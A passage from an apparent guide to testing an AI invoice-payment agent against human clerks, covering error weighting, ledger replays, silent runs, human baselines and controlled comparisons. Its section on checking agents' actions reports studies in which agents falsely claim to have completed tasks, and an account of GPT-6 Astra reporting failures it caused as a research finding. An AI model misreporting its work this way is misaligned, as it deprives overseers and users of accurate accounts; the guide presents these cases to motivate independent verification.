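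The last column ranks the types by frequency times severity. Ordinary invoices cause the most errors but cost the least, because in this example all their errors are wrong cost codes. The three-decimal invoices come first although they cause only 100 errors a year. That ranking depends on the average loss of $20,000, an estimate based on the assumption that the bank stops or returns most of the thousandfold overpayments. If the average loss were $2,000, these invoices would cost $200,000 a year and credit notes would come first. The company should check such an estimate with its bank before deciding what to fix.

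The ranking sets the order of work, but the agent must still meet the pass marks. It fails because all 1,600 credit-note errors are severe and the release claim allows only 200 severe errors a year.

Reweighting works only if the test invoices of each type are a random sample of that type. If the testers pick the most confusing credit notes, the 20% is too high, and reweighting credit notes as a whole won't correct it. For the same reason, failures from a guided search don't belong in this calculation. The testers should instead count how many real invoices resemble each one.

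The table has no rows for types that nobody has thought of. The testers can't list these types, but they can estimate how common they are in total. Suppose they sort a random sample of 5,000 invoices into types and find 15 types that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing method divides 15 by 5,000 to estimate that about 0.3% of future invoices, or 600 a year, will be of types that the sample didn't contain. The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort the invoices, and it assumes that next year's mix is similar.

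### When experts disagree about the right answer

Edge cases are often cases that the rules don't settle. In the *STELLAR* study by Sorokin and colleagues, ten BMW employees rated the same 30 answers. Their agreement was 0.62 on whether an answer was relevant but only 0.43 on whether it was direct enough, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AI judges also disagree. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, any two of the three judges agreed about 70% of the time, and much of their disagreement came from reading the rules differently.

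Two accountants should decide separately what the invoice agent ought to do with each edge case. If they disagree about which cost code to use for a laptop that marketing and IT will share, the testers can accept either one. If they disagree about whether to pay for a partial delivery, accepting both answers would hide a real problem, because the company has to either pay or withhold the money. Someone with authority then has to write a rule, or the company can have the agent hand such invoices to a clerk.

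### Exclusions and hand-overs

The company may decide that the agent shouldn't handle some types of invoice. Excluding credit notes and three-decimal currencies would give the clerks 8,200 invoices a year, about 4% of the total, and make the release claim easier to support. Richard and colleagues conclude that current testing can't justify broad claims about agents but may justify narrower ones with defined limits on what the agent does. They recommend that remaining uncertainties have an owner and conditions under which the evidence expires, so each exclusion should have a named owner and a review date.

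An exclusion works only if something can recognise the case when it arrives. An exclusion for "unusual invoices" is too vague to test. Ordinary software can recognise a dinar invoice from its currency code and check the ledger for unused credit notes, so those two exclusions do not have to depend on the agent's judgment.

The testers should check whether the agent misses invoices it should hand to a clerk and whether it hands over ones it shouldn't. If they send 299 invoices with credit notes and all of them reach a clerk, they can say with 95% confidence that the agent will miss fewer than 1% of such invoices, or fewer than 80 a year. They also need to send ordinary invoices, because an agent that hands over 3% of them would give the clerks another 5,754 invoices a year.

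After the agent hands an invoice to a clerk, the clerk still has to catch any errors in it. Richard and colleagues warn that having a person present doesn't guarantee effective oversight. The testers can measure how well the clerks catch errors by putting invoices with known errors in their queue, some with the agent's summary attached and some without. If the clerks catch 90% of the errors without the summary but only 70% with it, the summary is making them less careful.

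The test should include a busy day too. The excluded invoices average about 33 per working day, but many more may arrive at the end of the financial year. The testers should also leave several hand-overs unanswered and check that the agent doesn't pay while it waits and that someone gets a reminder before each invoice is due.

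## Checking outputs against existing records and systems

Clerks handled last year's 200,000 invoices, and the ledger shows whom they paid, how much and from which budget. The testers can give the agent the same invoices and compare its results with the ledger. They can then run the agent on new invoices as they arrive, while the clerks still make the real payments.

### Replaying past invoices

Engineers call a test on past cases a replay. To test the invoice agent this way, the testers randomly select 10,000 of last year's invoices, excluding any that engineers used to improve the agent, and connect the agent to a simulated bank.

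The agent must work from the records as they stood when each invoice arrived. If the testers connect it to today's ledger, the clerks will have already paid every invoice, and the agent may reject them all as duplicates. The ledger may also contain later corrections, which would reveal answers that nobody had at the time. The testers therefore have to rebuild the ledger for each date from backups or the log of changes.

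They then match each of the agent's payments to a ledger entry by supplier and invoice number, and compare the recipient, bank account, amount, date and cost code. Agent payments and ledger entries without a match need a separate list, because comparing only matched pairs would miss an invoice that the agent never paid.

Control totals, such as the number of payments in a batch and their combined value, provide a second check. If the agent pays one invoice twice and the matching program pairs only the first copy with the ledger, the totals will still differ. But totals can't replace item-by-item matching, because an overpayment of $500 and an underpayment of $500 cancel out.

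Before seeing the results, the testers should also set tolerances, which are the largest differences they will accept without review. The company might allow no difference in the recipient or bank account, one cent in the amount and two working days in the payment date. A percentage would be risky for amounts, since 1% of a $500,000 invoice is $5,000.

### Sorting the differences

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 invoices differ from the ledger by more than the tolerances allow. Accountants look into all 400 and assign each a cause.

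| Cause | Example | Invoices | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | The agent charges a repair to the equipment budget | 250 | Fix the agent |
| Ledger wrong | A clerk typed $1,540 instead of $1,450 | 120 | Correct the ledger and recover the money |
| Timing | The agent dates a payment 31 March, the clerk 7 April | 20 | Apply the same date rule to both |
| Definition | The agent records the amount with sales tax, the ledger without | 10 | Convert one to the other |

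The accountants should work from purchase orders, delivery notes and bank statements, without knowing which answer came from the agent. They may be tempted to label differences they can't explain as "timing" or "definition". To prevent this, the testers can apply the new date rule or conversion and check that the two records then agree. If the records still differ, the invoice goes back for review.

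GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, found similar causes of mismatches when it replaced the software that merges two versions of a program. GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes how engineers ran the old and new code on the same live requests. Users always received the old code's result, even if the new code crashed. The engineers started with 1% of requests and found that most mismatches occurred because the old code ran out of time. Most of the others were differences in timestamps, because the old and new code ran one after the other.

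With more requests, the engineers found real errors on both sides. The new code sometimes failed because its programmers had left out a step. The old code had two serious bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In one, a program reported how many conflicts it had found between two files, but the count returned to zero after 255. A file with 768 conflicts, three times 256, therefore appeared to have none, and the old code accepted a broken merge. Engineers who assumed the old code was right would have copied this bug into the new code.

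After four days of fixes, GitHub compared the two versions on all requests for 24 hours and found no mismatches. When GitHub (2023) later replaced the code for a related operation, it first tried the new method on every open proposal to change its own software, then compared the old and new code on live requests.

GitHub's tool for these comparisons can skip mismatches with a known cause (*Scientist*, 2015). This saves work, but the rule for skipping them has to be narrow. If the invoice testers skipped every difference in dates, they would miss payments that the agent made a month late.

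### Errors that the agent and the ledger share

GitHub could aim for zero mismatches because both versions were meant to produce identical merges. An invoice agent is unlikely to reach zero, and even a perfect match would not prove the agent right, since the clerk may have made the same mistake.

To find such shared errors, accountants check a random sample of 500 of the 9,600 matching invoices against the original documents. They find five on which the agent and the ledger are both wrong. That is 1% of the sample, which implies about 96 shared errors among all the matches:

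Estimated AI errors = 250 + 9,600 × 5/500 = 346

The agent's estimated error rate is therefore about 3.5%. The 4% mismatch rate is too high because the agent was not wrong in 150 of the 400 differences. Counting only the 250 errors among the differences gives 2.5%, which is too low because it leaves out the shared errors.

The estimate of 96 shared errors is based on only five invoices. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 errors in 500 runs from about 0.33% to 2.3%, or roughly 30 to 220 shared errors. The agent's error rate on the 10,000 invoices could therefore be from 2.8% to 4.7%, so the company can't yet tell whether the agent makes fewer errors than the clerks, whose rate is 4%. Checking more matches would narrow the interval. If 2,000 of them contained 20 shared errors, the estimate would still be 96, but the interval would be about 60 to 150, for a total error rate of 3.1% to 4.0%.

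Severe errors need even more checking. Suppose all 255 errors that the accountants found are wrong cost codes. By the zero-failure bound, if the accountants check 500 matches and find no severe error, there could still be up to about 57 severe errors among the 9,600, while the release claim is that there are fewer than ten in 10,000 invoices. The company could have software compare the amount and bank account on every match with the purchase order and the verified supplier record, then have accountants review the cases the software can't resolve.

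Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. Some have retested only the samples on which the two tests disagree and assumed that the matching results were correct. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects this practice in its guidance on diagnostic tests and says it knows of no scientifically valid way to estimate accuracy from the disagreements alone. To get an unbiased estimate, researchers also need to check at least some of the samples on which the tests agree, using a trustworthy reference. Repeating either original test doesn't help, just as running the invoice agent again can't show whether it or the ledger was right.

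The FDA also advises researchers to report "agreement" instead of accuracy when the older test is imperfect. A vendor whose agent matches the ledger on 96% of invoices should therefore report 96% agreement with the ledger.

Once engineers have fixed the causes of the 250 errors, the testers replay the same invoices to see whether the fixes work. They then need a fresh sample to estimate the new error rate.

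### When the ledger is a poor guide

Many organisations treat one database, called the system of record, as authoritative, but its figures can still be wrong. In the example, the ledger is wrong on about 216 invoices, 120 among the differences and an estimated 96 among the matches. A perfect agent would disagree with the ledger on all of them and appear to have an error rate of about 2.2%.

The ledger's error rate is below the clerks' 4% because accountants have since corrected some of the clerks' mistakes. The testers therefore need the original entries, rather than the current ledger, to measure how well clerks do at the first attempt.

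Training can make the ledger look more reliable than it is. If a vendor trains the agent on the company's past payments, the agent may learn the clerks' mistakes. Suppose clerks have always charged software subscriptions to the wrong budget. An agent trained on those entries will do the same, and each error will count as a match. Setting aside some invoices for testing prevents the agent from memorising their answers, but it doesn't remove this problem, because the clerks made the same mistake on those invoices.

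The comparison can also become circular. The FDA warns against comparing a new test with a procedure that uses the new test's own results, because this tends to exaggerate agreement. The same would happen if clerks could see the agent's suggestions and accepted most of them, because the ledger would then contain the agent's own answers.

Existing records lack some outcomes because of decisions made under the old process. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose the clerks rejected 200 invoices in addition to the 10,000 with payments in the ledger, and the agent would have paid 60 of them. Some of the rejected invoices may have been genuine, but the suppliers gave up. If the accountants can't find out, the agent could have made from 346 to 406 errors on the 10,200 invoices, or 3.4% to 4.0%, before allowing for chance.

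Overall agreement would hide this uncertainty. The agent and the clerks agree on 95.5% of the 10,200 invoices, but on only 70% of those the clerks rejected. For this reason, the FDA discourages reporting overall agreement alone and recommends separate figures for positive and negative results.

### Running silently on live invoices

In a silent run, the agent receives live invoices but its decisions affect nothing. The clerks shouldn't see its answers, which could influence their own.

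An agent that changes data is harder to run silently than software that only returns an answer. In CIO's *GitHub’s Scientist puts Ruby rewrites to the test*, a GitHub engineer warns against using the company's comparison tool when the new and old code write to the same database. The invoice agent therefore needs its own copy of the ledger as well as a simulated bank.

The agent's copy of the ledger will drift from the real one as the agent makes different decisions from the clerks. The testers can replace it every night with a fresh copy of the real ledger, so that Monday's mistakes don't affect Tuesday's results. But then they won't see how errors build up, for example when a wrong balance leads the agent to reject later invoices. A sensible plan is to refresh the copy nightly for most of the run, then stop refreshing it for a full month at the end.

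Having the agent and the clerks process the same invoices for a month is also a parallel run, the method that US federal advisers turned against partly because of its cost. An AI agent makes the second set of books cheaper to produce, but people still have to review the differences. If 4% of about 16,700 monthly invoices didn't match, people would have nearly 670 mismatches to review each month.

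Silent runs are most useful for finding problems that don't show up in archived data. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues studied a model at a Michigan hospital that predicts which patients will catch an intestinal infection, *Clostridioides difficile*. They ran it silently for almost a year on 26,864 hospital stays. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

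The model scored 0.778 on the previous year's archived data and 0.767 on live data. To find out why, the researchers later took the same live period from the archive and ran the model again, which gave 0.783. They could then split the fall into two parts:

Total gap = (archive, last year − archive, this year) + (archive, this year − live, this year)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The first part measures changes in patients and hospital practice, and the second measures differences in how the data reached the model. Here the data supply accounted for the whole fall, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance. The live feed failed on 10 of 356 days, and 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed at least once between the live and archived versions. On another measure, which also reflects whether predicted risks match actual rates, the change of year mattered more than the data supply.

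In May, the invoice company can make the same comparison by running the agent again on March's archived invoices. If the agent made clearly more errors in March than in the replay, the live inputs are a likely cause. Some attachments may have arrived late, or a clerk may have straightened crooked scans before filing them.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 on held-out images to 0.50 in the silent trial, where it classified every kidney as obstructed. The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the affected kidney barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC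 to 0.84.

Kwong and colleagues had used the first silent trial to find that fix, so they ran a second one on new patients. The retrained model scored 0.92 with images alone. If the invoice company changes the agent during a silent run, it should likewise run a second one on new invoices.

For both hospital models, the outcomes available to testers also depended on clinicians' past decisions. The Michigan hospital recorded an infection only if a clinician had suspected one and ordered a test, so a correct warning about an untested patient would count as a false alarm. Kwong and colleagues defined an obstructed kidney as one that surgeons eventually operated on, so a model could score well by copying the surgeons' habits.

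### What medical silent trials measure

Medicine has the most published experience with silent runs, but the runs vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, *Nature Health*, February 2026) searched three databases and found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria.

Nearly all the studies reported technical measures such as AUROC or the share of warnings that were correct. Far fewer checked the outputs against patients' true condition in the clinic, and they did so with varying thoroughness. The studies also included relatively little about how staff would use the tools or about consulting the people affected. Kwong and colleagues addressed some of this by timing how long their tool took and giving families a questionnaire.

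Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), but an international project called CANAIRI is writing some. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, wants such trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

Given the review's findings, the invoice company should set aside accountants' time before its silent run starts, because the run can produce thousands of results without anyone checking whether they are right. The company also needs to decide how long the run should last. Wakim's *How we migrated a live routing system using AI-assisted refactoring* describes how Datadog, a company that monitors software, compared the old and new versions of an internal system every 30 seconds for weeks before switching. For the invoice agent, the variety of conditions matters more than the number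 of comparisons, so its run should include at least one month-end.

### Checking what the agent changed

Testers can't rely on an agent's reports of what it has done, such as "paid $1,450 to Smith Ltd" from an agent that pays invoices. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of customer-service agents from eight model families, in which software checked the final state of the database. In 616 runs, or about 6%, the agent claimed to have completed a task that it had failed. One agent told a customer that a refund of $686 was on its way when the database contained no such refund.

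Such claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests independent checks discourage false claims, although only one set of tasks allowed them.

AI judges were poor at detecting false claims because they tended to accept confident language. When the best judge flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 13% of the false claims. A simple program that searched for telltale words caught 72%, but half of its flags were false alarms. Advani recommends checking the database directly where the stakes are high, which includes payments.

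The problem also occurs outside customer service. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. A fresh AI judge recognised most of these false claims by looking only at the final images the agents themselves had received.

A false claim can also spread to other records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a confirmed travel booking without checking the page, then added two "confirmed" events to a real calendar. If the invoice agent wrongly reports paying a supplier, it might also mark the invoice as settled and email the supplier a receipt. The clerks would then have no reason to look for the missing payment.

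The testers should copy the database before and after each test, list every change and compare the list with what should have changed. For an ordinary invoice, they would expect one ledger entry and one transfer, with the right amount, account and cost code. They would also check that nothing else, such as the supplier's bank details, had changed. The simulated bank's statement provides a separate record of the transfer.

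In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test agents on copies of 35 common business and personal services. Ordinary code checked specific facts about the final state, and an AI judge compared all the changes with a correct solution, allowing for other valid solutions. On tasks without special instructions, more than 90% of failures involved a wrong final state.

But the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. On tasks with special instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts had the right final state and an acceptable final message but broke an instruction. An invoice agent could pay the correct amount without first checking that the goods had arrived. Testers need the agent's action log to discover this, since the ledger would look the same either way.

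Some systems take a while to show a change, so *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checks that return true, false or unknown. A check on a pending bank transfer should return unknown, because treating it as false could lead the agent to pay again. The checks must be read-only so that testers can repeat them without changing anything.

### What bank supervisors expect

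Banks have their own rules for checking models against reality. The best-known US guidance was a 2011 letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The new guidance describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. This can include back-testing the model's past predictions. It also mentions tests on data from outside the sample or period that developers used. If results fall outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. Validation should generally come before first use, and a bank that can't wait should consider limiting how it uses the model. The section on validation doesn't mention running an old and a new model in parallel.

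SR 26-2 would not apply to the invoice agent even at a bank, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The agencies that issued it expect banks to choose suitable controls for such systems themselves. SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. KPMG, an accounting firm, reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including the kinds SR 26-2 excludes.

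Outcomes analysis is still useful for the invoice agent because it can reveal errors the agent shares with the ledger. Many suppliers send regular statements listing the invoices they consider unpaid. If the ledger and the agent both show a payment of $1,450 but the supplier's statement shows $90 still owing, the accountants have a reason to recheck an invoice that reconciliation counted as a match.

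## Choosing and measuring the human baseline

The release claim compares the agent with the clerks' error rate of 4%. That figure describes ordinary staff making a first attempt at an ordinary mix of invoices. The company would get a different figure by measuring other people or other conditions, for example:

| Who does the work | Invoices with an error |
|---|---|
| A temporary worker after one day's training | 9% |
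| The clerks at their normal pace | 4% |
| The clerks, after accountants' later corrections | 2.2% |
| The best clerk, with no time limit | 1% |

The reconciliation put the ledger's error rate at 2.2% and the agent's at about 3.5%. A vendor could truthfully say that the agent beats the clerks, even though the best clerk beats the agent.

Comparing the agent's 3.5% error rate with the ledger's 2.2% would be unfair, because accountants have already corrected the ledger but not the agent's work. If they later found the same share of the agent's errors as they find of the clerks', the agent's rate would fall to about 1.9%. They might find a smaller share, since their years of practice are in spotting people's mistakes.

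### Choosing the people

For a release decision, the baseline should usually be the existing process, with its ordinary staff, deadlines and second checks, because the company will keep using that process if it holds the agent back. It can't get the best clerk's 1% across all its invoices. If she takes ten minutes over each one, 200,000 invoices a year would take about 33,000 hours, or some 19 full-time people as good as she is.

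If a developer claims that a model can do a skilled scientist's work, the comparison may need to be with experts, because outperforming students is weak evidence for that claim. Novices are the right comparison for testing whether an AI system lets untrained people do something dangerous that they couldn't do without it.

The precision of the human baseline depends on how many clerks the testers measure, as well as how many invoices. Suppose the clerks' error rates average 4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the testers measure three random clerks from a large department, the choice of clerks alone gives the average a standard error of 1.5/√3, or about 0.9 points, however many invoices each clerk handles. With twelve clerks, it falls to about 0.4 points. A company that employs only twelve clerks can measure them all and remove this source of error.

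Recruitment and pay can also shift the result. Volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues. Clerks who earn a fee per invoice will probably hurry, and clerks who know that they could lose their jobs because of the test may check everything twice. Last year's original entries avoid these problems because the clerks did not know that anyone would use them as a baseline.

### Matching the conditions

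When clerks can't read a bank account number, they call the supplier. If the testers don't give them a telephone, the clerks will make more errors than they do at their desks, and the agent will look better than it should. Similarly, if the clerks already use an AI assistant to suggest cost codes, the baseline should be clerks working with that assistant.

People are expensive to test, so they often attempt only part of a test set. If the clerks handle 300 of the 3,000 test invoices, the testers should compare the clerks' results with the agent's results on the same 300.

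Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) address such choices in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They drew recommendations from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, turned them into a checklist and applied it to more than 100 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. Their checklist follows a baseline through five stages, which for the invoice company would raise questions like these:

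- **Design:** Do the clerks and the agent handle the same invoices, and has the company tried out the instructions on a few people?
- **Recruitment:** Do the clerks in the test represent the whole staff, and are there enough of them?
- **Execution:** How much time, help and pay do they get?
- **Analysis:** Do the same scoring rules apply to both sides, and does the comparison allow for chance?
- **Documentation:** Could another tester repeat the work?

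Many published reports document their human baselines poorly or don't include one. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that work with images and text. Of these, 52 had no human baseline. Of the other 49, only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test, and only one gave the screen resolution. Someone who glances at a small image for five seconds will probably score lower than someone who can zoom in for ten minutes, and readers of most of these reports can't tell which conditions applied.

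Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, a developer should report how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. The developer should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI test. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and provide another point of reference, such as experts' judgments.

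The invoice company could meet most of these requirements in two sentences: "All twelve clerks, each with at least a year in the job, processed 250 test invoices during normal hours with their usual software. Unlike the agent, they could phone suppliers."

### Setting the reference answer when people disagree

A common way to grade the clerks' and the agent's work is to have two accountants mark every result independently and a third decide wherever they differ. Suppose each accountant marks 96% of results correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The first two will disagree on about 7.7% of results, or 230 out of 3,000. After the third settles those, about 0.5% of the final marks will be wrong. The gain is smaller if the accountants share a misunderstanding, because two of them are then more likely to agree on a wrong mark.

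Before relying on the marks, the testers should measure how well the first two accountants agree. Percentage agreement is as misleading here as it is for an AI judge, because errors are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of results on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark.

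Suppose each accountant marks 20 of 500 results as wrong, but only ten of those are the same. They agree on those ten and on 470 that both mark as right, so *p*ₒ is 480/500, or 96%. By chance they would agree on 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. Although they agreed on 96% of the results, each accountant confirmed only half of the errors the other found.

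Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If each accountant had marked 200 of the 500 results as wrong and they still agreed on 480, kappa would be 0.92. The testers should therefore report the counts too, and shouldn't compare a kappa from a random sample with one from a set of edge cases.

### Why one person's answers make a poor key

Double grading costs more than using one experienced clerk's answers as the key, but a single person's answers can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a company grades two agents against the answers of a clerk who gave the wrong cost code on 40 of 1,000 invoices. Agent A makes 20 errors, all on invoices that she got right. Agent B makes 40, of which 30 are identical to hers, perhaps because the vendor trained it on her past work. Graded against her codes, A appears to make 60 errors and B at most 20.

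| | Real errors | Errors identical to the clerk's | Differences from the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Agent B | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Agent A differs from the clerk on 60 items, which are its own 20 errors and all 40 of hers. Agent B differs from her on only 20, which are ten of its own errors and the ten of hers that it didn't copy. Judged against the clerk's work, agent B therefore appears to make a third as many errors as agent A, although it actually makes twice as many.

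The company could also misjudge agent A by expecting it to match the key perfectly. Agent A agrees with the clerk on 94% of invoices, but a second clerk with the same 4% error rate who made different mistakes would agree with her on only about 92%. A fair test would give a second clerk the same invoices and report both agreement rates. The first clerk can't serve as the human baseline because she would score 100% against her own answers.

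Measuring human agreement is even more important for work with no settled answer. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, labelled with the preferences of experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time, while random guessing would give about 50%. A model that scored 77% would agree with the labels as often as a researcher does, even though it disagreed with nearly a quarter of them.

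### A standard taken from real jobs

An employer can also use the standard it expects of its staff as the baseline. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of requirements met on a rubric, which lists what Epoch would require of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model.

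The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

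*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks.

Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre, so whether work passes can depend on which human standard it is compared with. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that uses an AI judge to compare its staff with an agent should therefore check the judge for this bias.

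A baseline from real jobs includes demands that benchmarks often leave out, such as gathering context and following a house style. But the average score doesn't describe the whole job, because removing tasks that AI can already do lowers it. Epoch, for example, dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

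An employer may also expect more than its employees achieve in a first draft. A company that copies this method should grade some of its staff's drafts with the same rubric, after removing the names. If staff drafts average 90%, a score of 82% is only 8 points below human performance. That still wouldn't justify automatic payments if the missing items included the supplier's bank account.

### Comparing a model with the best of several experts

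Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) use a much more demanding baseline in *TasteVal*, which tests how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. It has eight tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model or person being tested describes each experiment, and a separate AI coding agent, the same one every time, carries it out.

The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, with at least two for each task. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts then worked under the same limits as the models, which were 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

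For each task, the baseline was the best attempt by any expert. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score, so a model that needs half as much as the expert gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison was partly indirect for the newest models, which they measured against an older model, Opus 5.0, before converting the results into human units.

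The best expert attempt is a higher standard than average expert performance, and it tends to rise as more experts try. If *k* experts and a model are all equally good and each makes one attempt, the model has a 1 in (*k* + 1) chance of coming first. With three experts, it would beat the best one only a quarter of the time. The winning expert may also have been lucky and might do worse on a second attempt.

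Opus 5.5's result is therefore stronger evidence than a win over the average expert would be. A multiplier below 1 is harder to interpret. Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84, was probably less efficient than the best human attempts, but it may still have been as good as a typical expert. Because this method compares a best human attempt with the model's average over several runs, *STREAM (ChemBio)* would call for a brief justification of the choice.

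Even with computing time matched, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. A laboratory with few chips may care most about computing time, but one with a tight budget would want to know what the experts and the model could each do with the same money.

The experts worked towards a clear numerical score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The human figures still came from attempts with the scoring visible. Experts might also have done worse with it hidden, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model compares with people under those conditions.

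AI models look much less capable of AI research when the human baseline is the result of a recent paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which models had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

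The two results are compatible because the human achievements used for comparison differ. The experts in TasteVal had 40 hours of computing, and their final submissions adapted or combined known methods without inventing a new component. The benchmark for InnovationEval was one published technique that had already succeeded, so the comparison leaves out all the human projects that failed.

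## Running a controlled comparison with the existing human process

Suppose the company sets the margin in its release claim at one percentage point. The agent may then be wrong on up to 5% of invoices, compared with 4% for the clerks, which is up to 2,000 more invoices a year. At $10 to correct each wrong cost code, the extra errors would cost up to $20,000 a year, far less than the clerks' time. The separate limit on severe errors still applies.

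### Deciding what to compare

People often confuse three comparisons.

| Comparison | With invoices | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against people | The agent pays without approval, and the clerks work without the agent | Can the agent replace the clerks? |
| People with AI against people without | Clerks choose cost codes with or without the agent's suggestions | Does the agent help the clerks? |
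| AI with human review against the current process | The agent prepares each payment and a clerk approves it, compared with what happens today | Should the company reorganise the work? |

How well an agent performs alone can differ from how much it helps the clerks. An agent that makes more errors than the clerks may still help them if its mistakes are easy to spot, and a very accurate agent may make them careless. Researchers often call a comparison of people with and without AI an uplift study, and RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) includes suggestions for running one. The invoice agent is supposed to pay invoices without approval, so the claim that it is ready for release depends on how it performs alone.

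### Paired, parallel and cluster designs

In a paired design, the agent and the clerks process the same invoices, so neither side gets harder ones. This works especially well with past invoices because the clerks have already processed them. The testers only have to run the agent and compare its results with the clerks' original entries.

AI and human results can also be paired on live cases if each side works independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) without seeing the AI's results. The AI read the same images as a third reader. Any case it scored above a set risk level went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither human reader had flagged it.

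Pairing doesn't work when handling a case once affects how it can be handled again. The company can't pay a real invoice twice, and a clerk who has coded an invoice without the agent's help will remember it when she sees it again with the agent's suggestion attached. The alternative is a parallel-group design, which assigns each invoice at random to one side or the other.

A cluster design assigns whole teams, offices or weeks to either the agent or the existing process. It suits changes that affect how a group works together, such as a new approval procedure that would cause confusion if only half a team followed it. The company needs several clusters with the agent and several without. If it compares only one team of each kind, it can't separate the agent's effect from the difference between the teams, however many invoices they process.

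### Spillover and blinding

Spillover happens when the treatment of one group affects the other. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice twice, and random assignment gives one copy to the agent and one to a clerk. If the agent and the clerk keep separate records, both will pay, though either might have caught the duplicate if given both copies. Testers can avoid this by assigning suppliers instead of invoices, a form of cluster design.

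The comparison can also change the clerks' workload. If the agent takes half the invoices and all the clerks still work on invoices full time, they have twice as long for each one and will probably make fewer errors than usual. The company should give them other work for half the day.

Graders also need to be blind to who produced each result. For payments this is fairly easy. The testers put the recipient, amount and cost code into the same table for both sides and remove anything revealing, such as a time stamp of 3 a.m. They can then ask the graders to guess which results came from the agent. If the graders guess correctly much more than half the time, something in the results still reveals their source.

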